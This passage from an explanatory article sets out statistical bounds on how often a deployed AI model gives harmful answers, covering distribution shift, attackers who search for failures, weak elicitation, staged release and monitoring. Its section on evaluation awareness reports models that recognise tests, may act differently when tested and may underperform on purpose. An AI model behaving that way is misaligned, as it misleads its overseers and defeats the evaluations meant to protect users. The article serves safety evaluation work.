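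Since w and e are judgments, an evaluator can show how much the conclusion depends on them. Varying w from 5 to 50 raises the 0.10% bound to between 0.5% and 5%. The rating of supporting knowledge that Wilson and colleagues recommend is also useful here, because a w of 20 from last month's logs of the same product would deserve more trust than a w of 20 from a meeting before launch.

### From rates to counts

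Over ten million requests, a bound of 0.10% allows 10,000 harmful answers. The corrected bounds of 2% and 3% allow 200,000 and 300,000. These are limits on the expected count, and the true count could be far lower or even zero.

By the rule of three, if n independent test answers are all harmless, N requests from the same population will produce at most about 3N/n harmful answers on average, at 95% confidence. To lower this limit to one harmful answer in ten million requests, the evaluator would need 30 million independent harmless answers, three times the number of requests in the deployment. Counting harmless answers is therefore not a practical way to justify a large release when the harm is so severe that even one case is unacceptable.

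Counting requests can also miss harm that builds up gradually. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that harm often results from a system's behaviour over many conversations, whereas many safety measures are tested on short interactions. If someone comes to depend on a model's bad advice over several months, the individual answers may not count as harmful. The evaluator would need the rate of harm per user over those months, which a test of separate prompts can't provide.

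### Users who search for failures

The average harm rate describes a user whose requests resemble random draws from the population, but a person who wants a harmful answer chooses the requests most likely to produce one. In the worst case above, the model always failed on a kind of prompt that made up 0.1% of the tested population. A user who discovers this and sends nothing else makes such prompts 1,000 times as common as in the test. With w = 1,000, the corrected bound is 100%, so the test places no limit on this user's success rate.

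A more useful parameter is the probability that an attacker with a given skill level and amount of time gets at least one harmful answer. Each trial is then a whole campaign, as in expert red-teaming. If 20 independent testers each try for a day and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a similar attacker succeeds in a day is 13.9%. This bound doesn't apply to a more skilled attacker, or to a similar one who has a month.

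Even a low probability of success per attacker may not be reassuring when many people try. If 1,000 independent attackers each have a 1% chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed. That person can then share the method, and if they do, later attempts are no longer independent.

The best attempt anyone will ever make is even harder to bound, because a sample of attackers may not include the best one. If testers fail to find a successful attack, that does not prove that none exists. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers. That total shows that successful attacks on those models existed, but it doesn't give a success rate because it leaves out the failed attempts.

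### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or less effective tools than later users will. Unlike sampling error, which can go in either direction, weak elicitation always makes a dangerous capability look smaller than it is.

An evaluator can correct for the number of attempts. Suppose an agent tries each of 100 randomly drawn tasks once and fails them all. The 95% upper bound on its success rate per attempt is 2.95%. If a user can make 20 independent attempts at each task and needs only one to succeed, the bound on the share of tasks completed is

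1 − (1 − 0.0295)²⁰ = 45%.

This bound also holds if some tasks are harder than others. For a given average success rate, repeated attempts help most when all tasks are equally hard, so variation in difficulty can only lower the share completed.

No similar formula exists for better tools or prompting. An evaluator can use the strongest set-up available, but someone may build a stronger one after release. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice therefore asks developers for a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for weak elicitation, later capability improvements, and safeguards that fail or that users get around. They find that developers' risk thresholds often omit it. The size of the margin would be a judgment, like w, and a developer who uses the upper confidence bound as the margin has allowed only for sampling error.

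### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Many published figures are for verbalized awareness, where the model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research observed such reasoning by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming (the hidden pursuit of a model's own goals). The paper also cites a rise in the rate from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the rate for the later Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in prior models.

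A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 verbalized awareness of tests less than its predecessor. Other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use, so the lower rate was not clear evidence of less awareness. For Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined the model's internal activations as well as its text. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

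Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them directly. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest.

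These scores do not measure how often models think about tests without being asked, or whether they then act differently. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided the models answer honestly. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble any one developer's traffic. The choice of conversations also matters, since in a separate experiment with real conversations, which AI model had written the replies explained 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

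Evidence about the effect on behaviour is more limited and mixed. Anthropic saw concerning hints of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but the effects on the model's behaviour appeared modest. Li and colleagues, however, cite several experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model expressed awareness of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

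The direction of the error is also uncertain. A model might behave better because it recognizes a test, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of 3,000 test prompts as tests and never answers those harmfully. Only the other 600 provide evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. If those 600 resemble real use and none gets a harmful answer, the upper bound on the harm rate in use is 0.50%, rather than the 0.10% calculated from all 3,000. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know which prompts the model recognized, or how many. If it recognized all of them, the absence of harmful answers provides no evidence about the harm rate in use. Kaur makes a related point about models that follow a single strategy whenever they infer that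 they are in a test. Combining more tests can't reveal more about such a model's safety than that strategy does.

### Evidence from real use

Grading a random sample of real requests avoids much of this. The prompts come from users of the released version, with its tools, so nobody has to invent a convincing test. If none of 3,000 requests sampled independently from one month received a harmful answer, the 0.10% bound applies to that month's requests without w or e. Extending the bound to the next month requires w and e again.

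The NIST study *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to identify obstacles to such monitoring. Logs can be scattered across many systems, and reviewing them may invade users' privacy. Usage data may not reveal what a user intended, which matters when a student and an attacker could ask the same question. Models may also behave differently when they detect monitoring, so observing real use does not completely remove the problem of models recognizing tests.

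Correct labels for answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, so developers may rely on automated graders, which miss some harmful answers. If a grader catches at least 80% of harmful answers, the flagged rate is at least 0.8 times the true rate. An upper bound of 0.10% on the flagged rate then gives an upper bound of 0.10%/0.8, or 0.125%, on the true rate. The 80% figure has to come from human checks of real answers, including ones the grader passed.

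When a developer knows the mix of real requests but can't grade them, reweighting the test results can help. Suppose a test had 300 medical prompts and 2,700 others, and half of real requests are medical. Six answers were harmful, all to non-medical prompts. The overall rate in the test was 0.20%, but weighting each group by its share of real requests lowers the estimate to 0.11%. The simple correction with w = 5 gives an upper bound of 2.0%. Bounding each group separately, with half the error level for each, and then averaging the two bounds gives 0.85%. Reweighting gives a lower bound here because it accounts for the absence of harmful answers to medical prompts. It still assumes that the medical prompts in the test resemble real ones, and it can't correct for kinds of prompts missing from the test.

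Reweighting also requires the developer to know what people use the model for. Ziosi and colleagues find that data on where and how people use models are limited, and that outsiders often have to reconstruct usage from surveys and voluntary reports. An independent evaluator may therefore have to rely on the developer's unverified usage figures, which are the most important input to the calculation.

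Releasing a model in stages limits the damage if w was too low. At a harm rate of 2%, a first stage of 100,000 requests would produce about 2,000 harmful answers, compared with 200,000 over ten million requests. The developer can grade a sample from each stage before deciding whether to continue, applying the correction for repeated looks. But the first users are often selected customers, and people who want to misuse the model may arrive only when access is open to everyone, so a clean first stage provides little evidence about them. Staging also offers less protection when a developer publishes the model's weights, because such models are "impossible to retract", as one workshop participant told NIST.

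The developer needs a new evaluation after a change to the model, its tools or its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe reassessment after new safeguards as an established principle of risk management, but Rao and colleagues list when to re-evaluate among the questions that practitioners have not settled. The assumptions behind the bound suggest a partial answer. A developer who assumed w = 20 can decide before release to retest when any kind of request becomes more than 20 times as common as it was in the test, or when the share of use outside the test exceeds e. To check this, the developer has to sort requests into kinds, which is easier than judging whether each answer was harmful. This check would not detect a change in how the model answers the same requests, so the developer would still have to keep grading a sample of answers.
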